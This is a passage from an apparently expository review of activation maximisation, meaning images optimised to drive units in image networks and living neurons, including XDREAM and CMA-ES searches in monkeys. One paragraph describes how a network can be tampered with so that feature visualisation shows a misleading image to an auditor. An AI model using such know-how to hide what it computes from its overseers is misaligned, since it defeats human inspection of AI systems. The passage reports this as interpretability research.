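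The search also retested the ten best images from each round in the next one, so an image that had scored well by luck would tend to lose its place. Because each round measured responses afresh, the average response to all the images in the final round is free of selection bias, as long as the experimenter did not pick that round because its average was the highest.

A search that uses an encoding model has no measurement noise, but it selects for the model's errors in the same way. Rerunning the model gives the same error, so the fresh trial has to be a recording.

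### Adaptation and drift

A search on a living brain can take hours, during which the neuron's responses may change for reasons unrelated to the images. Neurons adapt to repeated stimulation by firing less, electrodes shift, and animals become tired or less attentive. If the experimenter tests the photographs in the first hour and the optimised images in the third, a 20 per cent rise in the neuron's response to all images looks like a successful search, while a fall can hide a real effect of the optimisation.

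The solution is to mix reference images with the optimised ones throughout the session. In each round, Ponce and colleagues showed 40 evolved and 40 reference images once each. For one neuron, the response to the evolved images rose by about 50 spikes per second during the session while the response to the reference images fell by about 15, so drift could not explain the rise. The response to the reference images changed significantly in 15 of 46 searches. The average change for each monkey ranged from a fall of 11 spikes per second to a rise of 9. In two searches, the group discarded the first 17 or the last 35 rounds because someone had adjusted the threshold at which the equipment counted a spike.

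Reference images cannot reveal every kind of adaptation. The evolved images come to resemble one another, so a neuron may adapt to their shared features while still responding normally to varied photographs. Similarly, gull chicks in the replication of Tinbergen's experiment lost interest in the model they saw most often. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) reports a test for this in the visual cortex of monkeys, which saw one optimised image more than 50 times in each of 37 sessions, among variations on it. Only three recording channels showed a significant trend, and in all three the response rose slightly. Adaptation of this kind was evidently small when images appeared for a tenth of a second.

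In their main experiment, Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once on the same site and mixed the images from both at random, so that any drift would affect both searches. They also showed ten fixed reference images repeatedly. Ten images are enough to reveal drift but far too few to estimate a natural range, so an experiment may need a separate reference set for each purpose. Wang and Ponce kept 154 of 170 sessions after excluding those that were unstable or too short. Excluding sessions is also a form of selection, so the experimenter should fix the rule before seeing which sessions succeeded.

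### Five questions to ask of a claim

1. Did the researchers measure the response or predict it? An activation computed inside an artificial network counts as measured if the claim is about that network.
2. How large was the reference set, and did it suit the system? It should include the kinds of natural input that the neuron, brain region or unit is most likely to favour.
3. Did they compare the optimised input with the maximum of that set? Beating a percentile or the mean supports only a weaker claim.
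4. Did they match low-level properties such as contrast, brightness, size and position? If they did not, the input may owe its advantage to one of these and not to its pattern.
5. Did they retest the winner on fresh trials, mixed with the strongest natural inputs? If they did not, some of its advantage may be luck or drift.

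## Gradient ascent on image networks whose weights are known

Artificial networks avoid most of the difficulties of measuring living neurons, because a computer can calculate a unit's activation without noise for every photograph in a large reference set. Anyone with the network's weights can also calculate the gradient, which gives how fast the activation would rise as each pixel became brighter. Activation maximisation uses the gradient to change an image step by step until the activation of a chosen unit stops rising.

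### The search, step by step

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. Their objective was to

maximise *a*(*x*) subject to |*x*| = *ρ*

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for the image *x*, with all the weights fixed, and |*x*| is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Holding |*x*| at a constant *ρ* stops the search from winning through contrast alone. For a unit in the first layer, the best image is simply proportional to the weights, as in the earlier example of a linear unit. Deeper units have no such formula, so the program repeats two operations:

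*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*

*x* ← *ρx* / |*x*|

Adding the gradient, multiplied by a step size *η*, moves the image a short way uphill, and the rescaling restores its length. Training also follows gradients, but it changes the weights, which stay fixed here.

A two-pixel image can illustrate a gradient step. Pixel values are relative to mid-grey, so they can be negative, and *ρ* = 1. Two intermediate units compute *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), and the target unit computes *a* = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂. For the starting image (0.8, 0.6), *h*₁ is 1.4 and *h*₂ is 0.2, so *a* is 1.8. Brightening the first pixel raises both intermediate units, so its gradient is 1 + 2 = 3. Brightening the second raises *h*₁ but lowers *h*₂, so its gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. With *η* = 0.1, the image moves to (1.1, 0.5), which is then rescaled to (0.91, 0.41), where *a* is 2.32. Further steps lead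 to (0.95, −0.32), where *a* reaches its maximum of 3.16.

A search that starts at (0.6, 0.8) ends with a much lower activation, 1.41. At the starting point *h*₂ is zero and small changes leave it at zero, so the gradient is (1, 1) and the search stops at (0.71, 0.71). The result can therefore depend on the starting image. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine starting images, giving each pixel a random value between 0 and 1. They stopped each search when the activation no longer rose by much, and kept the image with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, but their networks were small, with inputs of 28 by 28 or 12 by 12 pixels.

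Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give settings for a much larger network, GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They took 2,560 steps per image and usually maximised a whole channel. For an output category, they preferred to maximise the logit, the raw score *z* that the network computes before it converts all the scores into probabilities:

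*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A search that maximises *p*ₖ can succeed by lowering the other categories' scores without making the image look any more like category *k*.

The same steps work on an encoding model, where they raise a predicted response. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that gradient ascent on TRIBE v2, a model of the human brain, produced a pattern with a predicted response in a face area about four times as large as the one for a photograph of a face. The steps don't work directly on text, because a word cannot change by a small amount.

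### Where the noise comes from

On a large network, plain gradient ascent usually produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but that people cannot recognise as anything. Olah and colleagues trace part of this noise to the network's design. Many layers sample their input only at every second position or pool neighbouring values, so some pixels influence more of the later computation than their neighbours do. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and every step adds this pattern to the image. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the rest of the noise.

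Noise can also raise the activation more than a smooth change of the same size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the program changes each of them by a tiny amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the activation, the total rise is about *ε* times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which can be large even if each value is small. A smooth change has to move neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so where their gradients have opposite signs the effects cancel. Photographs contain little fine-grained noise, so training does little to stop the network responding to it.

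### Remedies and what they cost

In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman applied the method to output categories and subtracted a penalty *λ*|*x*|² from the objective. The penalty shrinks every pixel value by a fixed proportion at each step, so only pixels that the gradient keeps pushing in one direction retain their contrast. The resulting images contained recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) that such a penalty makes images more recognisable but slightly lowers the network's confidence in the category.

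A total-variation penalty reduces the noise directly, because it grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both also weaken real edges, which many units respond to, although some filters blur flat areas but preserve edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such measures to get clearer images.

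Jitter came from DeepDream, which Google engineers published in 2015. DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer, and so exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to. With jitter, the program shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, which favours patterns that still raise the activation after a shift over noise that raises it only in one exact position. Olah and colleagues also rotated the image by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5 per cent. In effect, the search then maximises the average activation over many slightly different images, which lowers the activation it reaches on any single one.

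Fourier parameterisation represents the image as a sum of waves. In photographs, coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. The program adjusts a number for each wave, then multiplies it by a scale *s*, based on that wave's typical strength in photographs, to get the wave's strength in the image. In plain gradient ascent, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by *s*, and converting the result back into an image multiplies it by *s* again. A fine wave with a tenth of the scale of a coarse one therefore grows a hundredth as fast for the same gradient. The best possible image stays the same, but the search is more likely to reach a smooth one first. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the technique only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images.

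A stricter version, called MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its value in a typical photograph and lets the search change only the waves' positions. The optimised image therefore also matches ordinary photographs in contrast at every scale, but the search cannot find a unit's preference for an unusual mix of coarse and fine detail. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies MACO to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another.

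The strongest constraint comes from a generator *G*, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z* into an image. Anh Nguyen and colleagues used one in 2016. The program maximises *a*(*G*(*z*)) by changing *z*, so it can reach only images the generator can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but nobody can be sure which details come from the unit and which from the generator. Responses can still exceed the natural range. Xiao and Kreiman's search also used a generator, and it found images that activated units in CaffeNet more strongly than 1.4 million photographs did.

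Images optimised with these regularisers usually still activate units more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used Olah's method on ResNet-50, another network that classifies photographs, and found a large gap between the activations for optimised images and the highest activation for any natural test image. The gap was smaller in a version trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, and a few units in that version responded slightly more to some photograph than to their optimised image. Much of the gap in an ordinary network may therefore come from sensitivities that this training removes.

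### Near-certain classifications of unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune asked whether an image that a network classifies with near-certainty must look like that category. They tested LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs. Besides gradient ascent, they used evolution, which keeps the highest-confidence image for each category and randomly changes it. One version changed pixels independently, and another evolved a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition.

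For LeNet, both kinds of evolution produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. The pixel version took fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with independently evolved pixels. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across categories was 22 per cent, although 45 categories had reached at least 99 per cent. With the patterned images the median was 88 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence.

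Many of the patterned images contained a feature of the category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. They often repeated this feature many times, and deleting some copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. The network therefore added up evidence from the parts regardless of whether their arrangement was possible.

Some of the images depended on quirks of a single network. The group gave each patterned image to a second AlexNet, trained on the same photographs but from different random starting weights. The second network chose the same category as the first for 64 per cent of the images, but both were at least 99 per cent confident for only 6 per cent. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on the category for only about a fifth of the images.

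Nguyen and colleagues attribute the results to the network learning boundaries between categories rather than what the members of each category look like. The region it classifies as "baseball" may be vastly larger than the part that contains photographs of baseballs, and a point far from every boundary gets high confidence even if no training image lies near it. Retraining only partly supports this explanation. AlexNet became much harder to fool when retrained with an extra category for fooling images, and its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88 to 12 per cent, but LeNet became no harder to fool even after 15 rounds of retraining.

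These confidence scores all lie within the natural range, because probability cannot exceed 100 per cent and many photographs already come close to it. The experiment shows that when an image produces as strong a response as a good photograph, this is no evidence that the image resembles one.

### Whether the images explain a unit

An optimised image can activate a unit strongly without showing what the unit does when the network processes photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such images help people predict a unit's response to photographs. Each participant saw reference images that activated a channel of Inception V1 strongly and others that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were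 either photographs or images optimised by Olah's method.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with optimised images. Guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 91 and 72 per cent. Experts did no better than laypeople, and optimised images helped no more for channels chosen for being easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones.

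The comparison may favour photographs, because they naturally resemble the ones that participants had to judge. Borowski and colleagues defend it by arguing that explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how a unit behaves on natural inputs. They also deliberately made the task easy by taking the two new photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range, so 82 per cent is close to the best that these optimised images can achieve.

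A later control experiment shows that such scores overstate understanding. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the same test in which they replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. This shortcut cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs, because when Borowski and colleagues showed one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, participants scored 73 per cent with a photograph and 64 per cent with an optimised image.

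Geirhos and colleagues questioned whether optimised images are reliable at all. They first built a deceptive unit *A* from an existing unit *F* that responds to feathers, another unit *D* that responds to doughnuts, and a detector *E* that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image:

*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*)

If *k* is large enough, *A* equals *F* for photographs and *D* for everything the search tries. Activation maximisation therefore produces an image of a doughnut for a unit that responds only to feathers when shown photographs. Modifying every output unit of Inception V1 in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A supplier could deceive an auditor who relies on optimised images, but only by deliberately tampering with the network.

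Their second test used an unaltered Inception V1. In every layer, they compared the activations for photographs of a category with those for images optimised for the same category. They scaled similarity so that 1 was the value for two photographs of the same category and 0 the value for photographs of different categories. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only towards the end. An image optimised for "cat" thus activated the cat output through largely different processing from a photograph of a cat. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, because photographs from two other collections, one of which contained none of the network's categories, resembled one another much more in this test. The experiment covered only ten categories and the output layer of one network.

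Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's extremes can predict its other activations. Someone who knows the images with the highest and lowest activations, and both values, can guess the midpoint for every other image and never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because two units can share both extremes and differ greatly on other images. This is a worst case, and real units may be easier to predict, as the scores above 50 per cent suggest. The group point out that the limit also applies to a unit's most activating photographs, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images.

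Before either study appeared, Olah and colleagues had argued for using optimised images because they separate what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies it, whereas photographs show what tends to occur together. For one unit, a single optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they optimised several images together, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded differences between them, some of the results had no eyes. This suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture, which fitted the photographs that activated it, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

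Evidence from human users has not supported the causal argument. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Roland Zimmermann and others that found no evidence that optimised images gave people a better causal understanding of a unit than simpler alternatives did. But critics and defenders agree on much of how the method should be used. Olah and colleagues wrote that it would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always using it together with photographs, and using it to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis.

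### Vision transformers and newer methods

Newer networks have shown the same weaknesses in recent tests. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) optimised images for output categories and then had the same network classify them. With MACO, one large vision transformer put only 44 per cent of its own optimised images in the intended category, and another only 25 per cent. With the Fourier method the figures were 25 and 17 per cent. The search had raised the chosen logit, but irrelevant features in the image had often raised another logit more.

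The VITAL method adjusts the image until the spread of activations in several layers matches the spread for a set of reference photographs, rather than maximising the activation. This discourages repeating one feature many times. The two transformers classified 99.8 and 89.6 per cent of these images correctly, and 58 participants found them easier to understand than images made by older methods. However, the method starts from photographs that already represent the category or activate the unit, so some of the improvement may come from those photographs.

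Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also give up the maximum. They draw images from the distribution

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x* among natural images and *s*(*x*) is the activation. With *β* = 0 the samples are ordinary images, and increasing *β* favours images that activate the target more strongly. An image generator of the diffusion type, which turns noise into a picture step by step, produces the samples. They demonstrated the method on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without category labels. VITAL and this method suit someone who wants to know what a unit usually responds to. For testing whether any image can exceed the natural range, direct maximisation is still the better tool.

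Researchers also now study features more often than single units, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. A feature is a pattern of activity across many units that corresponds to a single concept. Olah and colleagues had already found a single unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and the image that activates such a unit most strongly may show only one of the things it responds to, or a mixture. Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a few features at a time.

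Photographs can also fail to show what a feature responds to. Features in the early layers of vision transformers often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the patches that activate each feature most instead of the whole photograph. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses no example images. It gives the network a blank white image, turns the feature on artificially and has an attached language model describe the result.

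Researchers now often show optimised images beside photographs. Colin and colleagues did this for features of six vision transformers. For each feature, they showed people a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and maps of where it was active in each. Participants then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature or described the feature in words. The study did not isolate the MACO image's contribution. It did show that people can be confident and wrong, because participants gave their most confident descriptions for DINOv2, the model whose features they were worst at locating.

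## Evolving images from the firing of living neurons

Nobody can read the connection weights of a living neuron, so an experimenter cannot calculate which change to an image would raise its firing. All the experimenter can do is show images and count spikes. Suppose *z* is a list of numbers from which a generator *G* makes an image, and *f* is the neuron's average response to an image. Each presentation then gives one noisy measurement,

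*r* = *f*(*G*(*z*)) + noise

and the task is to find the *z* for which *f*(*G*(*z*)) is highest. Researchers call such a search gradient-free. They call the experiment a closed loop, because the recorded responses determine which images come next.

The main constraint is time. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, report that a search is usually limited to 1,000 to 3,000 image presentations, which take 20 to 40 minutes. Each image is generated from a list of 4,096 numbers, so the search could not test the effect of every number separately even if the responses had no noise.

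The idea dates from the 1970s, when researchers used a method called Alopex to build visual patterns from the responses of cells in the frog's tectum, the main visual centre of its midbrain. In work published in 1979, they checked the patterns by moving a small spot across the visual field and noting where it made the cell fire. The correlation between the Alopex pattern and the resulting map was usually between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement, and up to 0.9 after smoothing or averaging.

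In 2008 Yamane, Connor and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates, to search for shapes that strongly drive neurons in the macaque's inferotemporal cortex (IT). Many cells in IT, a late stage of visual processing, respond to complex shapes. The algorithm varied the curvature and orientation of three-dimensional shapes, so it could find only preferences for features that those shapes can have. Ponce and colleagues, who name this work as their inspiration, wanted to search a much wider range of images.

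### How XDREAM breeds images

Their method, XDREAM, uses a generator that other researchers had trained to reverse part of CaffeNet. One of CaffeNet's later layers represents a photograph as a code of 4,096 numbers, and the generator learned to turn this code back into the photograph. The search adjusts the code instead of the finished image's 196,608 pixel values, so it has 48 times fewer numbers to change. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) explains that codes unlike those in the training data can produce images that resemble no object.

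Ponce and colleagues tested the generator's range by having it approximate pictures unlike its training photographs, including a Monet painting and an image of Neptune. They then replaced the neuron with a formula that scored images higher the closer they were to a target picture. XDREAM evolved images similar to the targets from those scores alone.

A search on a real neuron goes through these steps:

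1. The program begins with 40 codes that produce blurred grey textures.
2. A monkey looks at a small dot, for drops of water or juice, while the 40 images appear one at a time among 40 reference images. Each stays on for 100 milliseconds, and a blank screen follows for 100 to 200.
3. The program scores each image by the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the rate in the first 60 milliseconds, which serves as a baseline.
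4. The ten codes with the highest scores pass into the next generation unchanged.
5. The program breeds 30 new codes. Each inherits unequally from two parents, in the proportion 75 to 25, and each of its numbers has a one-in-four chance of a random change.

The new generation of 40 then goes through the same steps. Any code from the previous generation can become a parent, with a probability proportional to exp(*s*/2), where *s* is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the generation's average. A code two standard deviations above the average is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one, and a code one standard deviation below is about 0.6 times as likely. This fairly mild selection limits the influence of a single score that is high by chance.

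Showing the 80 images in a generation took at least 16 seconds. Searches ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the dot.

### Trials on artificial units

Ponce and colleagues first tried XDREAM on CaffeNet, evolving images for 100 units in each of four layers with 10,000 presentations per unit. In every layer, most evolved images activated their unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million ImageNet photographs did. The image evolved for a honeycomb-detecting unit activated it about 1.4 times as strongly as the best photograph. The ideal images for first-layer units can be determined directly from the weights, and the evolved images resembled them.

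Xiao and Kreiman obtained similar results with five other network designs and with a network trained on scenes, except in the early layers of two networks. The final activation varied by less than 10 per cent (one standard deviation) between different sets of random starting codes. Starting from photographs helped only in the higher layers, and only when they were the 20 photographs, out of 1.4 million, that activated the unit most. An experimenter would not know which photographs these were for a neuron.

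These tests had no noise, so Xiao and Kreiman then imitated a neuron by drawing each response at random around its true value, with a good photograph producing about 20 spikes on average. The search still beat every photograph for typical units in two of CaffeNet's middle and later layers, but in the output layer it did no better than a random sample of photographs. A failed search on a noisy neuron is therefore poor evidence that no stronger image exists.

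### The results in monkeys

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of six monkeys. Each search targeted one recording site, where an electrode picked up spikes from either a single neuron or several that the equipment could not tell apart. The average response to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 of the 46 searches. The average rise per animal ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second.

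For one neuron, the images developed into a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with several dark spots, on a plain background. Repeat searches on this neuron on other days produced similar but not identical images. Among photographs, the neuron responded most to the torsos and faces of monkeys. Searches at another site repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background, and those at a site that responded to pictures of places produced straight-edged shapes. However, some details came from the generator. A patch with a characteristic shape appeared to the right of the centre in several images and in simulated searches that involved no neuron.

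The group compared the highest single responses to evolved and natural images in each of the 46 searches. The difference was significant in 25 searches, and the evolved image produced the higher response in 24 of those.

This comparison gives the evolved images an advantage. A search of 250 generations creates about 7,500 different images, whereas the reference sets in the searches that the paper illustrates contained either 108 or 2,550. The 108 pictures of faces, bodies, places and line segments cover very little of what a monkey might see. Selection bias also means that the highest response in thousands of single trials is partly due to chance. The 24 wins show that evolved images can drive many sites harder than a modest set of pictures can, but they don't show that evolved images drive sites beyond their natural range.

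The retests on fresh trials matter more. Two days later, the group retested the neuron that had produced the brown object. The late evolved images drew stronger responses than either the early ones or the 2,550 natural images. This is good evidence that this neuron responded beyond the range produced by a large set of natural images.

A second follow-up, in three monkeys, used many more photographs. The group used AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, to search collections of about 60,000 and 100,300 photographs for the ten most similar to an evolved image, ten of middling similarity and the ten least similar. They then recorded the same site's responses to all 30 during the same session. The most similar photographs produced stronger responses than the other two groups, and the evolved images produced the strongest of all. However, the group compared averages, and a photograph that AlexNet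 rated as less similar might still have driven the neuron more strongly.

The group retested two sites in one monkey most thoroughly, showing each image 25 to 36 times. At these sites, the evolved images drew stronger responses than images designed with an encoding model fitted to the same sites' responses to photographs. The model underestimated the responses to the evolved images and overestimated the responses to its own designs.

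At the site that responded most to a masked and gowned animal-care worker, the photographs produced an average of 4 more spikes per second than the evolved images, a difference of 3.7 per cent of the site's maximum rate. The evolved image bore some resemblance to the same figure, although the search had started from grey textures and did not use the photographs to generate new images. The search had found the right kind of image but not the strongest one, so the response to an evolved image is a lower limit on what a site can produce.

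### Changes of position, groups of neurons and V1

IT neurons tend to rank images in the same order when the images move, shrink or rotate. Ponce and colleagues tested this invariance in two monkeys with three natural and three evolved images, each at three positions, three sizes and four angles. The ranking was more stable for the natural images than for the evolved ones. They suggest that a neuron's invariance depends on how effective the test images are, and is weakest for the most effective ones.

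The choice of images may explain part of this difference. The three photographs were a close, a middling and a distant match to an evolved image, chosen as the nearest, an intermediate and the farthest, so the neuron should respond to them very differently. The three evolved images all came from the final generation and probably drew similar responses, so a small change could alter their order. A fairer test would use natural and evolved images whose responses are equally far apart. Even so, an optimised image may lose much of its advantage when it moves or changes size, so a retest has to show it at the same position and size as in the search.

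The same procedure works on a group of neurons if the program scores each image by the average response across an array of up to 32 sites. In three monkeys, the median rise in this average was 9.4, 27.8 and 30.7 spikes per second. Firing increased at 61 per cent of individual sites in the first monkey, and at 99.5 and 93 per cent in the other two. Because the image is evolved to raise the average, a single neuron in the group may respond more to a different image. Ponce and colleagues suggested that, since the method works on averaged responses, it could also work with coarser signals such as fMRI.

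They also ran six searches in a seventh monkey's V1, where many cells respond to edges at particular angles. They measured each site's response to striped gratings and compared its preferred angles with those in the part of the evolved image inside its receptive field. The correlation averaged 0.59, against 0.01 for shuffled pairs, so the searches had recovered the sites' preferred angles without any information about them.

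### Choosing the search algorithm

Ponce and colleagues had not extensively tuned their genetic algorithm. Xiao and Kreiman compared it with two methods that estimate the gradient from responses alone. Finite differences tries small changes to a code and moves in the direction that appears to raise the response. Natural evolution strategies estimates the direction from a set of random variations. Without noise, both did better than the genetic algorithm in the later layers of CaffeNet and worse in the earlier ones. With noise, finite differences did worse in every layer tested and often failed to find a good image, because noise can easily hide the effect of a small change. Natural evolution strategies matched the genetic algorithm in two layers and did worse in three.

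Wang and Ponce later tested 12 gradient-free algorithms on units in two networks, with 3,000 presentations per search and three levels of noise. The best was CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a single central code *m* and draws each new code from a cloud around it:

*z* = *m* + *σ* × (random variation)

After measuring the responses, CMA-ES moves the mean *m* towards a weighted average of the best codes and adjusts the step size *σ*. It also gradually stretches the cloud of sampled codes along directions that have worked well. On average, CMA-ES reached 70 per cent of the highest activation any algorithm achieved for the same unit, while random sampling reached 14 per cent.

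A second round included the genetic algorithm. Across all conditions, CMA-ES reached activations about two thirds higher than the genetic algorithm did, with an advantage of 96 per cent without noise and 46 per cent at the highest noise level. Wang and Ponce then compared a faster version of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm in 14 experiments on two monkeys. They excluded two experiments in which neither algorithm raised the firing rate. In the other 12, the final response was on average 44 per cent higher with CMA-ES, close to the result for the noisiest artificial units.

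Covariance matrix adaptation, the feature that gives CMA-ES its name, contributed almost nothing. It reshapes the cloud at a rate that falls with the square of the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions the cloud stays practically round. Wang and Ponce attribute the success to a local search that mostly moves along directions that change the image, and to steps that become finer over time. The image depends largely on the direction of the code, treated as an arrow from zero. This arrow grows longer during the search, so a step of the same size turns it through a smaller angle.

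The 44 per cent gain also affects how to read the 2019 results. If the genetic algorithm typically stopped well short of what another algorithm could find, a better search might have let the evolved images win some of the 21 undecided comparisons.

### Textures and objects

Even a better search algorithm can only find images that the generator can make. In their 2026 experiment, Wang and Ponce therefore ran two CMA-ES searches simultaneously, each with its own generator. One used DeePSim, XDREAM's generator, which tends to produce textures and fragments rather than whole objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects from a code of 256 numbers. DeePSim reproduced arbitrary photographs more faithfully, whereas BigGAN tended to turn everything into an object.

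They recorded from V1, the intermediate area V4 and posterior IT in two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if the response in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two.

| Area | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Picking the best pair of generations from a session raises the probability of a chance success above the nominal 1 per cent. This cannot explain the contrast between the generators, because the same selection applied to both searches and the object searches in V1 never succeeded.

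The final responses followed the same pattern. In the 24 V4 experiments where both searches succeeded, the final texture images drew 90 per cent of the site's highest average response and the final object images drew 78 per cent. In posterior IT, both drew 82 per cent. In all three areas, object images drew stronger responses than textures in the first generation, but the textures caught up within a few generations in V1 and V4. In posterior IT, the object searches approached their peak in fewer generations, an average of 17.7 against 22.3 for the texture searches.

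The two searches usually produced pictures that looked quite different overall. At one site in posterior IT, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird on grass, with a similar curve in the bird's neck. An experimenter who had used only BigGAN might have described the site as preferring birds. Wang and Ponce used AlexNet to estimate which part of each image best accounted for the firing. Maps from two searches at the same site agreed only slightly more than maps from different sites, with median correlations of 0.13 and 0.004 respectively. The researchers conclude that these neurons respond to local features that can occur in many objects, although such a small correlation leaves room for other explanations.

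Preferences in posterior IT also changed during the response. Texture images drew more spikes between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and object images drew more from 110 milliseconds onwards. The searches maximised the average response from 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the two kinds of image scored equally well. A search that counted only early or only late spikes might have produced different images. The face cells that change their preferred axis during a response also suggest this.

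In every network layer that Wang and Ponce tested, even those that classify objects, DeePSim images produced higher activations than BigGAN images, so artificial units did not show the shift towards objects. Tests on network units predicted the advantage of CMA-ES over the genetic algorithm well, but they would have been a poor guide to which generator suits IT. The generators differ in design, training and number of dimensions, so the comparison cannot show which property matters. It also used only ten reference images, too few to show whether either kind of image drove responses beyond the natural range.

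In further experiments, which added two monkeys, Wang and Ponce tested how neurons respond to images around the end point of a BigGAN search. They moved away from the final image in both directions along 10 to 20 independent axes and recorded the response at nine points on each. When the search had raised firing strongly, 52 per cent of the axes that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve, and 12 per cent gave one that rose or fell throughout. After weak searches, 25 per cent gave a bell-shaped curve and 36 per cent gave one that rose or fell throughout.

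A steadily rising curve may therefore have a peak outside the tested range. This could also be true of the face cells that fire more and more as a face becomes more exaggerated, which seemed to have a best direction but no best face. The IT sites with bell-shaped curves did have a best image, at least along those axes and among the images that BigGAN can make, and further exaggeration along the same axes weakened their response.

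## Designing images with a model fitted to neurons

An evolutionary search occupies the animal for as long as it runs, and all its presentations serve a single neuron or group. An encoding model separates the recording from the search, so a computer can search overnight on behalf of every neuron in the recording. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Record the responses of many neurons to hundreds or thousands of natural images, and repeat some of the images to measure the noise.
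2. Fit an encoding model to these responses and test it on images left out of the fitting.
3. Start from random noise and follow the gradient of the predicted response, as in activation maximisation, within a limit on contrast.
4. Show the finished image to the same neurons, mixed with natural images, and compare the measured responses.

Two groups carried out this procedure at about the same time. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo worked on V4 in monkeys (*Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, 2019). Walker and Sinz worked on V1 in mice and named the cycle an inception loop.

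### The form of the model

The features in these models are the activations of an image network's channels at many positions. A spatial mask selects the part of the image that affects the neuron, and a list of weights sets how much each channel counts. The predicted response to an image *x* is

*r*(*x*) = *g*( Σₖ *w*ₖ Σₚ *m*ₚ *φ*ₖₚ(*x*) + *b* )

where *φ*ₖₚ(*x*) is the activation of channel *k* at position *p*, *m*ₚ is the mask's value at that position, *w*ₖ is the channel's weight and *b* is a constant. The function *g* is usually one that keeps the prediction from falling below zero.

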